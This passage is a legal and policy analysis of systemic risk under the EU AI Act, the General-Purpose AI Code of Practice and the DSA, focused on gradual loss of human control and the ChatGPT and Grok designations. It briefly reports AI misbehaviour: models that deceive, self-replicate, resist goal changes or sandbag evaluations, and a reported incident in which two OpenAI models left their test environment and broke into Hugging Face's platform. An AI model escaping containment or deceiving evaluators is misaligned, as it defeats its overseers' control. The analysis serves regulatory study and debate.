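The phrase probably comes from the Act's origins. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, explain that the law rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market and that the Commission's first draft, from 2021, was largely about product safety. ChatGPT's popularity put general-purpose models on the agenda in 2023, when the Parliament was also trying to give fundamental rights more weight. Governments including France, Germany, Italy and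 Spain challenged the Parliament's position, and the negotiators compromised. But the legal basis cannot fully explain the market test, because the DSA has the same legal basis and no such test.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the test can be read more broadly without changing the law. On their view, law created the Union market and fundamental rights are among its foundations, so an attack on those rights is also an impact on the market. They concede that the wording is not conclusive. A narrow economic reading would cover some slow harms more easily than others. A fall in wages from 60% to 40% of output would obviously be an impact on the market, but if a parliament stopped forming its own judgment on bills, someone would have to express that harm in economic terms before the definition applied.

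For a future revision, they propose to:

- delete the market impact from Article 3(65), since the effects on health, safety, rights and society are enough of a filter together with the other elements;
- stop limiting systemic risk to the most advanced models;
- write the criteria for which providers must comply as a separate rule, based for instance on computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size.

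Until then, they want the Commission's guidelines or a new recital to state that an impact on the market includes effects on fundamental rights.

### Why the scope is narrow

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice had a practical reason for keeping the scope narrow. They wrote demanding safety measures on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would be in the top tier. This is compatible with Carey's count of about 25 models, since one company can have several. If the same measures applied to every provider above 10²³, a start-up with one modest language model would need much the same safety programme as OpenAI, or the measures would have to be much weaker for both.

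This is a good reason to bind few companies, and Hacker and colleagues accept it, listing sparing small firms, giving clear rules and concentrating enforcement as legitimate grounds for a threshold. But it doesn't justify limiting which risks those companies must assess. At present a large provider can leave out a risk on the grounds that smaller models pose it equally. If the law decided which companies to bind separately from which risks they must assess, the same 5 to 15 providers would have to assess that risk, and the start-up would still be exempt.

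The separation would have drawbacks too. A provider can test whether its model helps with a weapon, but would find it much harder to judge how much it contributes to a change in society that hundreds of other models also help cause. The assessments might be long and vague. Even so, the largest providers probably have the best data on how people use AI, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Uncertainty built into the category

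Carey makes the more basic criticism that legislators did not know what dangers general-purpose models would pose, used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for that ignorance, and then made the uncertainty permanent in law. The definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match the best existing models is circular, and the threshold reflects how a developer trained a model but does not indicate what might go wrong. He borrows from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote of empty formulas that leave every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening.

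He uses fishing regulation to illustrate the danger of building present knowledge into law. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, following the scientific advice of the time. Experts later questioned this because taking out the large fish left a poorer genetic stock for breeding more large fish. Rule-makers have even less science to start from with AI.

The threshold gives providers fairly good certainty about whether they must comply, because they can count their computation in advance, but almost none about which risks they must look for. Carey expects providers to fill that gap, because they have the expertise, and to favour risks that they can measure by technical means. For example, it is easier to score a model on a weapons test than to measure its effect on democracy. Harmonised standards, which the EU usually uses to turn broad duties into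 detailed ones, might one day help, but the European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

Carey also finds a gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems. Harm appears only once someone builds a model into a product, such as a chatbot for a tax office, but the duty to assess systemic risk lies with the model's provider. Unless the product counts as high-risk under other parts of the Act, its maker has little more than transparency duties. Carey admits that extending the systemic-risk duties to product makers could overburden small firms.

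### Whether "society as a whole" covers a slow change

Recital 110, which explains what legislators meant by systemic risk, leaves more room for slow harms than the definition itself. It mentions foreseeable negative effects on "democratic processes", a broader term than elections. It also states that risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle and that they grow with reach as well as capability. The risks "include, but are not limited to" those it names, so the list is open.

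The recital also mentions control, but in the sense of a system that stops doing what people want. Among the risks that international approaches have identified "so far", it lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it goes on to include models that copy themselves or train other models. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose control while every system does exactly what its users ask. A provider could therefore show that its model follows instructions perfectly even though the model contributes to that loss of control.

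The recital's list ends with the risk that "a particular event could lead to a chain reaction" affecting a whole city, field of activity or community, much as a shock spreads in a bank run. This item does not limit systemic risk to changes triggered by a single event. The same list includes bias and disinformation, neither of which needs such an event, and a recital cannot add a condition that Article 3(65) does not contain.

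The phrase "the society as a whole" seems wide enough to cover a slow change, because nothing in the definition requires an event or a deadline. A population that no longer has much say in how its country is run has suffered a negative effect in any ordinary sense. A provider's lawyers would probably reply that the phrase follows health, safety, security and rights, so it should cover only harms of a similar kind. They could add Jedlička's point that people may resist, so the outcome is not reasonably foreseeable. The first argument is fairly weak, because the recital includes democratic processes. The foreseeability argument is stronger, and its strength depends on how much evidence of the change exists when the case comes up.

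### The four questions

The AI Act's definition can cover a gradual loss of human control, but only the part that the most advanced models make significantly worse. It therefore applies more easily to AI taking over skilled work and official decisions than to everyday chatbots influencing opinion. The DSA is almost the reverse, because its reference to civic discourse most naturally covers influence on opinion.

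A risk can meet the Act's definition of systemic risk without any particular event having occurred. Applying the definition does require comparing models, which in practice takes measurements that incident reporting under Article 55 will not produce. A company could track the share of decisions that its customers let a model make without human review, and whether it rises with each new release, but the Act does not specifically require this.

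The comparison between models helps when several companies contribute to a harm, because it sets the most advanced models against less advanced ones. If five leading providers all sell to the same newspapers, none of them can cite the other four to show that its risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. They can still argue that less advanced models would do the same job. Hacker and colleagues treat the combined effect of many models, and of models inside public institutions, as systemic risks in their own right, whereas Article 55 addresses each provider separately.

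Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate the risk but does not prescribe how. The provider could make a model flag decisions that need a human, or forbid certain public uses in its terms. But it would often know little about how a town hall uses a drafting tool it bought from another company, and that company might have no duty to find out.

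## How the Code of Practice chose its four risks

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not list those risks. The Code of Practice names four that its signatories must always assess. The experts who wrote the Code began with a longer list in November 2024. Over eight months they dropped or merged several entries, including some of the closest to a gradual loss of human control.

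The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of member states, took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They commented on each draft, and the drafters usually explained what they had changed in response.

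### Six risks, then five

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The entry on persuasion covered election interference, but also "loss of trust in the media" and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which can both happen without anyone planning them. Signatories could also look for further risks, and the drafters suggested effects on democratic processes, economic stability and "human agency", among others.

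Under the same draft, a risk could be gradual or sudden, open or hidden, and intentional or not. It could also reinforce itself or have no identifiable actor behind it. Kulveit and colleagues' account of people losing influence through many separate decisions to automate fits this description well. The description did not require anyone to assess such a risk, but a company that did so would have been using the Code's own terms.

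The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) followed on 19 December with five "selected" risks. It merged the automation of AI research with loss of control and called the result "loss of human oversight". It defined this risk as the inability to oversee and control "powerful autonomous general-purpose AI", with examples such as a model that evades oversight or deceives people. This definition is narrower than the name, which seems also to cover a ministry that has stopped checking what its software decides.

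The drafters also narrowed the entry on manipulation, replacing trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge with large-scale election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse. Knowledge can become more uniform without anyone organising it, because millions of people put their questions to the same few models.

The second draft was stronger than the first in one way, because it committed signatories to considering a set of risks outside the selected list, which the first draft had made optional. The set included large-scale negative effects on human agency, and the danger that one failure could do widespread damage because so much depends on the same few models. Such reliance builds up slowly, even if the failure is sudden.

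The drafters also published the considerations behind their choice. Some came from the definition in Article 3(65). Others concerned whether the harm can happen fast, set off further harm, be hard to reverse, or result from the acts of a few people. On speed, the drafters kept only high velocity and dropped the earlier option of a "gradual" risk.

Finally, for practical reasons, the drafters preferred risks that major international frameworks already recognised, that earlier work had shown to be at least partly assessable, and that could be "meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers". These criteria are reasonable for a document that companies have to carry out, but they count heavily against a collective harm. A provider can test in its own laboratory whether a model helps to break into a computer network, but not whether a country's citizens are losing influence over their government,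 because that depends on other companies' models and on decisions by people who have never been its customers.

### Four risks and two kinds of protest

On 11 March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) cut the list of selected risks to four by moving discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The drafters wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but better addressed by other parts of the AI Act or other laws, including the DSA. They also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because commenters had found the original label clearer.

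Human agency and reliance on a small number of models no longer appeared, even in the appendix. The drafters did not explain these omissions separately. Their general reason applies much better to discrimination, which the EU has long prohibited, than to human agency, which no law in their list protects as such.

Signatories had to take up a risk from the appendix only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters also narrowed the required forecasts to when models would gain dangerous capabilities, because commenters had objected that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict than capabilities. The objection is correct, but a gradual loss of influence is an outcome, and no single capability marks its arrival.

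Civil society groups protested mainly about fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued that a model first had to reach the top tier, and then each risk had to be specific to advanced capabilities. CDT thought the Code should also consider scale, because the AI Act's preamble states that systemic risks grow with reach. It also argued that, contrary to the drafters' premise, prejudice did grow with capability. Research on dialects had found that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against it.

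CDT then examined the other laws that were supposed to fill the gap. Like Carey, it found that the AI Act's product rules leave gaps. It also pointed out that the DSA would reach a model provider only if the company also ran a very large platform or search engine that relied on the model. This point applies at least as strongly to human agency. A company that sells a model to ministries and law firms, but runs no very large platform or search engine, would have no duty under the DSA to consider how its model affects public life.

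*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, made the same complaint. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, 5Rights and The Future Society. They objected that the third draft turned the investigation of risks into "an optional risk selection process by model providers". Independent assessors would not catch the omissions, because they would examine only the risks the provider had identified. The letter cited a separate protest by members of the European Parliament and others who had negotiated the AI Act. It also suggested that the cuts were made because the chairs were under great pressure to shrink the Code so that as many companies as possible would sign. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the working groups, also complained that the draft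 moved away from the Act's spirit.

Others thought four risks were too many. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, argued in its comment *EU AI Act* (2025) that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and mitigate. It described "loss of control" as closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard. On manipulation, it objected that developers could decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and as "manipulation", although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It also argued that small and open developers could not prove they had been diligent about risks on which scientists had not agreed.

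The science-fiction remark is less convincing now. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The complaint about measurement is stronger, and it is a greater problem for slow harms than for any of the four listed risks. If a risk needed an agreed test to be listed, a harm like gradual loss of influence would be excluded. It could be listed on CDT's view, under which scale matters.

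### The final text

The Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the third draft's four risks, now called "specified systemic risks". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter in full, with a statement by its chairs.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
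|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks on the main list | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Control over AI | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Illegal discrimination | Main list | Main list | Appendix | Example to draw on |
| Human agency | Suggested | Signatories must consider it | Absent | Absent |
| Democratic processes | Suggested | Signatories must consider them | Appendix | Example to draw on |
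| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Example to draw on |
| Speed of the harm | Gradual or sudden | High velocity | High velocity | High velocity, as one of six contributing features |

The protest had some effect. Signatories must now list further, potentially systemic risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power", the last of which none of the drafts had mentioned. They then analyse each listed risk and decide whether it is systemic. A company must therefore consider democratic processes, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it reached its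 list.

Concentration of power comes closest to the subject of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though it covers only part of it. If three companies end up advising most of Europe's governments, power has clearly become concentrated. But people could also lose influence to many competing systems, none of them dominant, and the phrase would not describe that.

The entry on loss of control covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, so the object of control is always a particular model. A tax authority might use the same assistant for ten years. Its technicians could still change the assistant's instructions or switch it off at any time, so under this definition nobody would have lost control. But if the officials who knew how to assess complicated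 returns had retired and nobody had trained successors, switching off the assistant would stop tax collection. The definition does not cover this loss of a practical alternative to the model.

The definition of harmful manipulation expanded again after March. The third draft had required that a model cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. The final version covers the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, by "targeting" either very large numbers of people or those who take important decisions, and it mentions damage to democratic processes. Beliefs now count even if no particular decision follows from them, which makes it easier to cover slow changes in opinion. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim. An assistant that gives every user the same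 mild, sensible summary of each party's programme has no such aim, although it might narrow the range of opinions in a country.

### What makes a risk count

Appendix 1 divides the features of systemic risks into essential and contributing ones. The essential features are the three conditions in Article 3(65). The six contributing features are meant to inform a company's judgment, and the Code doesn't require a minimum number of them. A gradual erosion of collective human control has most of these six features.

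| Contributing feature | Gradual erosion of collective human control |
|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Yes for skilled work and official decisions, less clearly for influence on opinion |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| Can materialise rapidly | No |
| Can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Yes, because losses in one area speed up losses in others |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes |
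| A few actors or events can trigger it | Mostly no, because it results from many separate decisions |

A signatory could not properly leave out a harm merely because it is slow. But the reference to high velocity still draws attention towards sudden harms. The reason for it, that a fast harm may outpace efforts to stop it, is only partly sound. A slow harm leaves time to respond if somebody is measuring it, but if nobody is, people may no longer have the means to reverse it by the time they notice.

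The appendix also lists sources of risk. Several are relevant here, including a model's number of business users and end-users, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems, and the vulnerability of the social environment. A company that worked through the list conscientiously would have to consider how people use its model as well as what the model can do.

### From scenario to decision

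For every risk that a signatory identifies, including the four specified ones, it goes through the same steps before placing a model on the market:

1. It writes scenarios of how the risk might come about.
2. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from research literature, forecasts, expert panels, or surveys of how AI affects people.
3. It tests the model. Evaluators try to bring out its full capabilities, so that a model that underperforms, by accident or on purpose, does not appear safer than it is.
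4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
5. It compares the result with criteria that it has set in advance, adding a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it and assess it again, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. After release, the signatory must keep monitoring the model's effects.

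The criteria are usually risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier the model has not reached. For manipulation, a company might test how often a conversation with its model changes people's voting intentions. If a human canvasser changes the minds of 4 people in 100 and the model changes 5, the company could place the model in a low tier and set the next one at 15. Tiers like these work for effects that one conversation can produce, but they would miss effects that take years of conversations.

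If tiers do not suit a risk, and it is not one of the four specified ones, the Code lets the signatory define other criteria. A company could, for instance, treat a risk to democratic processes as unacceptable once more than a certain share of its public-sector customers let the model act without human review. Nothing in the Code prevents such a criterion, but the company would have to choose to adopt it and then restrict its own product because of it.

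Scenarios and surveys can capture slow harms only if people are willing to reason beyond the available evidence, and the Code's preamble encourages this. Its precautionary recital concerns risks that the scientific data are not yet sufficient to assess fully. In that recital, signatories recognise that they should consider the "extrapolation of current adoption rates" when identifying systemic risks. This idea first appeared in the second draft.

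Extrapolation can greatly change the assessment. Suppose that models write most of the articles in 3% of a country's local newspapers, and that the share doubles every year. At 3% the effect on public debate is negligible, and a company that estimates probability from past harm would ignore it. After four years the share would be 48%. The doubling may well stop long before then, since early adopters are often unlike everybody else, so a straight projection is only a reason to investigate. But it corrects the main weakness in how platforms score risks under the DSA, which is that harms without past cases rank low. The recital has less force than a commitment, and it applies to identifying risks. The Code does not specify how much weight a projection should carry in deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

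The Code also requires providers to repeat their assessments. They must update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if the model's use, or its integration into other products, changes materially. The requirement to update after a material change suits slow harms better than anything in Article 55 itself. One exception to the six-monthly update covers models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. Even if the number of people who rely on such a model grew tenfold, its provider would have to update the report only if it recognised the growth as a material change.

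### The safe reference model

Another exception covers models that resemble one already considered safe. Under Appendix 2, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The signatory must foresee no materially different scenario. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. There must also be no other reasonable ground to think that the risk has materially increased.

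A model that qualifies is exempt from some of the heavier duties, such as evaluation by independent outsiders. The rule saves work, since a company that releases a smaller and cheaper version of an assessed model learns little from repeating every test. The third draft allowed this only for models derived directly from the safe one, and its drafters warned that an overly broad definition could open a "big loop-hole". The final rule drops that requirement but adds the benchmarks for the particular risk, which makes it stricter in that respect.

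A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's own assessment, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This is an odd starting point for judging a slow harm, because the models of early 2025 may already have been contributing to it. The comparison can also miss gradual change if companies keep replacing the reference model with newer ones.

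The benchmarks do not measure how many people use a model. For example, 100,000 engineers might use a reference model whose successor becomes the default assistant on 100 million phones, and the two models could have identical scores. A careful company could not rely on the scores alone, because the Code lists the number of users as a source of risk and such an increase reasonably suggests more risk, but the company makes that judgment itself.

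### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must also report serious incidents that their models directly or indirectly caused. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

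The initial report must give at least approximate start and end dates for the incident, along with the harm, its victims and the chain of events. The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the incident. A gradual loss of influence has no chain of events that starts from one output, and nobody could say on which day a company became aware of it. Incident reports may still reveal parts of a slow change, because companies must include connected patterns they detect in monitoring and may combine similar incidents. If 40 local authorities wrongly refused benefits because officials had stopped checking a model's advice, the reports together would show that habit as well as the errors. They would not cover authorities where officials had stopped checking but the model happened to be right.

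### Signatories and their frameworks

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show their compliance in some other way.

Each signatory writes a safety framework that sets out its criteria and procedures, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, whereas the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports. The public may therefore never learn how a model provider dealt with risks to democratic processes, for example.

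Two of the largest AI companies moved in opposite directions on manipulation in 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The Code made manipulation a mandatory subject in July. In September, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its own framework, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Neither company's approach is designed to address unintended influence.

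Before the Code existed, companies had shown little interest in risks beyond the four. The drafters had pointed to nine companies' frameworks as evidence of existing industry practice, but according to *Civil society's urgent warning*, only one of the nine set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. The evaluation group METR (2025) later wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code, and described its purpose as addressing "potential catastrophic risks". That is a reasonable reading of the chapter's priorities, but it probably makes companies that use the example less likely to look for gradual risks.

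### Enforcement since August 2026

Shortly before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chairs had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to create a foresight unit, because staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. With so few staff and such urgent deadlines, the office will find it hard to look for changes that take years.

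The break-in at Hugging Face showed how much the office depends on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, and called on the office to use its powers more actively. 高 reported that the Commission has since opened three channels for outsiders. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with AI providers can report violations confidentially. The confidential channel meets another of the chairs' requests. A union or a journalists' association could use the public complaint channel to argue that a provider had ignored a slow harm, though it would need evidence of what the provider's assessment contained.

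The formal requests for information that the office sent on 24 August, which Mätzler described, seem to be its most significant public step so far. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined a model provider or demanded a recall. Such requests are a natural way to ask a company why it left a risk off its list, and the office would not have to prove harm to ask.

The Commission has described the risks more broadly than the Code's four. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced that providers of the most advanced models must deal with threats to fundamental rights, "loss of human control", manipulation and cybersecurity. This is a news agency's summary of a press release, so the wording may not mean much. If the Commission does think every provider must address threats to fundamental rights, companies that follow only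 the Code's mandatory list could be doing too little.

### The four questions

The Code's wording covers parts of a gradual loss of human control, but mostly outside the four specified risks. Among those four, "loss of control" refers to control over a model, and "harmful manipulation" refers to strategic influence on people. Democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power are closer to gradual loss of control, but signatories only have to consider them and may then set them aside. Human agency, the most direct term, was dropped during drafting.

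Companies can identify and assess a risk without waiting for an event, and the precautionary recital encourages them to act on a trend. Incident reports, however, do require an event. Risk tiers must be based on a measurable capability, but companies may use another kind of criterion for risks outside the Code's four. The lack of a capability threshold therefore does not justify leaving out a slow harm.

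Each signatory assesses the risks from its own model and must consider how that model interacts with others. The Code encourages companies to share methods and cooperate, but none of them has to estimate the combined effect of their models. The AI Office receives all the reports and could compare them, but it has so few staff that it would probably have to set aside more urgent work to do so.

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it or keep the model off the market, a stronger consequence than any under the DSA's duty to mitigate. The Code's example safeguards include filtering training data, making a model refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. These work against misuse and malfunction. Staged access could also slow the spread of a model into public offices, and a company could offer its customers tools that help officials maintain their skills. The company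 would then be limiting the use of a product that does what its customers want, based on a criterion it had written itself.

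## ChatGPT and Grok under both laws

The Code of Practice lets OpenAI set aside risks to democratic processes, but the DSA will soon require it to assess ChatGPT's effects on civic discourse, because the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law on 31 August 2026. The chatbot Grok came under the DSA because it is built into the social network X. The Commission opened a case over Grok in January 2026, after people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children.

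### How a chatbot became a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots, but Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that three years earlier, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web, they proposed treating it as a search engine. OpenAI has since made search part of the product, and people can set it as their browser's default search engine. OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the ordinary duties of a search engine in its transparency reports since 2024, so the remaining question was whether the service was large enough for the extra duties.

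ChatGPT's search function is well above the DSA threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 120.4 million in October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*. The figure for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. That is almost a third higher and about three and a half times the threshold.

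The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it generates answers and can also search the web. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* contrasts it with Reddit, which counts as a platform because its users create and share posts. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The legal category therefore depends on whether a company builds its model into a social network, as well as on what the model does.

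Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, points out that the duties now apply to a system that writes answers, whereas a traditional search engine retrieves and ranks pages. A person who gets one paragraph instead of ten links leaves the choice between sources to the assistant. This makes the category a slightly awkward fit but the duties more important.

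Press reports differ on when the duties start. Stanciuc gave the end of November, but the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets a period of four months, "by January 2027". The first platforms came under the duties in August 2023, and their reports were published in November 2024. At that pace, OpenAI's first report would come out in spring 2028.

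The Commission's notice lists electoral processes, but not civic discourse, among the risks that the three new services must assess. The list is only a summary, and Article 34 still names both. But most platforms treated the two as the same thing in their first reports, and a company that wants to read the duty narrowly could take the list as some support.

### Search alone, or the chat as well

The 159.1 million people used ChatGPT's search function, and they are only some of its users in the EU. In many conversations, the model answers from what it learned in training, without searching the web. The main open question about the designation is whether OpenAI must also assess the effects of those conversations.

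According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. The comparison could help OpenAI because it suggests that one app can contain both a designated service and an undesignated one.

Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless see a way to bring the chat function under Article 34. The article covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. If that argument fails, they would rely on the design of the search function. The model's training data and the way it ranks what it finds both affect the answers that search users get, so an assessment of search would have to examine the model, which also answers in the chat.

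OpenAI could object that a related system normally supports the main service, as an advertising system supports a social network, whereas in ChatGPT the chat is the main product and search is one of its tools. The company could add that the Commission counted only search users, so extending the duty to the chat would bypass the user threshold.

The objection is a reasonable reading of the wording, but it leads to odd results. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT which party would do most for tenants. For the first, it searches the web and cites four pages. For the second, it answers from memory without a source. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess only the first answer, although the second gives the reader no sources to check. OpenAI also designs the software that controls when ChatGPT searches, so it could narrow its own duty by making ChatGPT search less often.

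The Commission may first settle the meaning of "related systems" in the Grok case. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and found that Grok is offered in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. She wants the Commission to set clear limits so that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments at will. Such limits would presumably also apply to OpenAI.

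### What an assessment of civic discourse would examine

On a social network, the company mainly chooses which posts people see. An assistant selects the sources and then writes the text, so there is more to examine and the company can attribute less of the content to its users.

Recital 84 of the DSA lists algorithmic amplification and curation as drivers of systemic risk, which Vermeulen and Lemoine apply to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. They add that media pluralism is a protected interest under area (b), so OpenAI should also examine how its citations affect publishers' visibility. It could ask ChatGPT the same 1,000 political questions every month in each of the EU's 24 official languages and record which sites it cites. If ten outlets supplied 60% of the citations in Slovenian one year and 80% the next, the range of sources would have narrowed, even if every answer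 was correct.

Some errors are easy to classify. Hacker and colleagues place false information about candidates or voting procedures under the clause on civic discourse and elections, and false statements about individuals under fundamental rights. But an accurate answer can also steer people through its framing. For example, an assistant might always open its answers on pension reform with the cost to the budget and mention pensioners last. Testers can look for this by reversing the question, changing the order of the parties, or writing first as a left-wing voter and then as a right-wing one. They would still need a view of what a balanced answer looks like, and Griffin's objection that such choices are political applies fully here.

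OpenAI could estimate how much people rely on ChatGPT for voting advice by using its logs to count how many ask whom to vote for and how often they open a cited page. If 96 out of 100 people never open one, the summary may be all they have read on the subject. Logs cannot show whether they also read a newspaper or argue with a colleague, so the company would need surveys as well. Sorting conversations by political content is also risky because EU data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive. Aggregating or sampling the data would reduce that risk but not remove it.

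A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers could place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Its risk assessment must therefore now cover its advertising system too, and it must publish an archive of ads. Earning money from each additional conversation gives OpenAI less reason to encourage people to look elsewhere.

Vetted researchers will be able to check some of this, because their right to internal data will extend to OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using that right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. Researchers without vetting have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. That right is less useful for ChatGPT than for X, where most posts are public, because usually only one user sees each ChatGPT answer.

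### Who supervises what

Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Hacker and colleagues quote, is meant to spare companies covered by both laws duplicate work. For models and systems built into very large platforms or search engines, the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified".

The presumption makes sense for risks that both laws cover. OpenAI would gain little from writing two reports on election disinformation. But it would still have to assess whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon or can evade its developers' control, risks that an assessment of a search engine is unlikely to cover.

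The condition helps less with slow harms, because the presumption ends only once someone has identified the uncovered risk. Suppose OpenAI limits its DSA assessment to search and then relies on recital 118 for effects on democratic processes. Nobody would have assessed how the chat affects political opinion or identified the gap. The Commission could answer that a recital has no binding force of its own and that the presumption cannot extend to uses the DSA assessment left out, but it would first have to notice the omission.

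The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment in force since 27 July 2026, settled who supervises such services. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office is exclusively competent for an AI system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is, or forms part of, a designated platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

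| What the rules cover | ChatGPT | Grok | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, under the AI Act | OpenAI's models | xAI's models | AI Office |
| The AI system, under the AI Act | ChatGPT | Grok as built into X | AI Office |
| The designated service, under the DSA | ChatGPT as a search engine | X | Commission's DSA staff |
| Use by an unrelated organisation, under the AI Act | A town hall that drafts letters with it | A newspaper that writes captions with it | National authorities |

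The last row matters most for the transfer of official decisions to AI. Among organisations that use these systems, the AI Office supervises only those in the same group as the provider. If 300 town halls in nine countries came to depend on ChatGPT, nine sets of national authorities would supervise how they used it. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.

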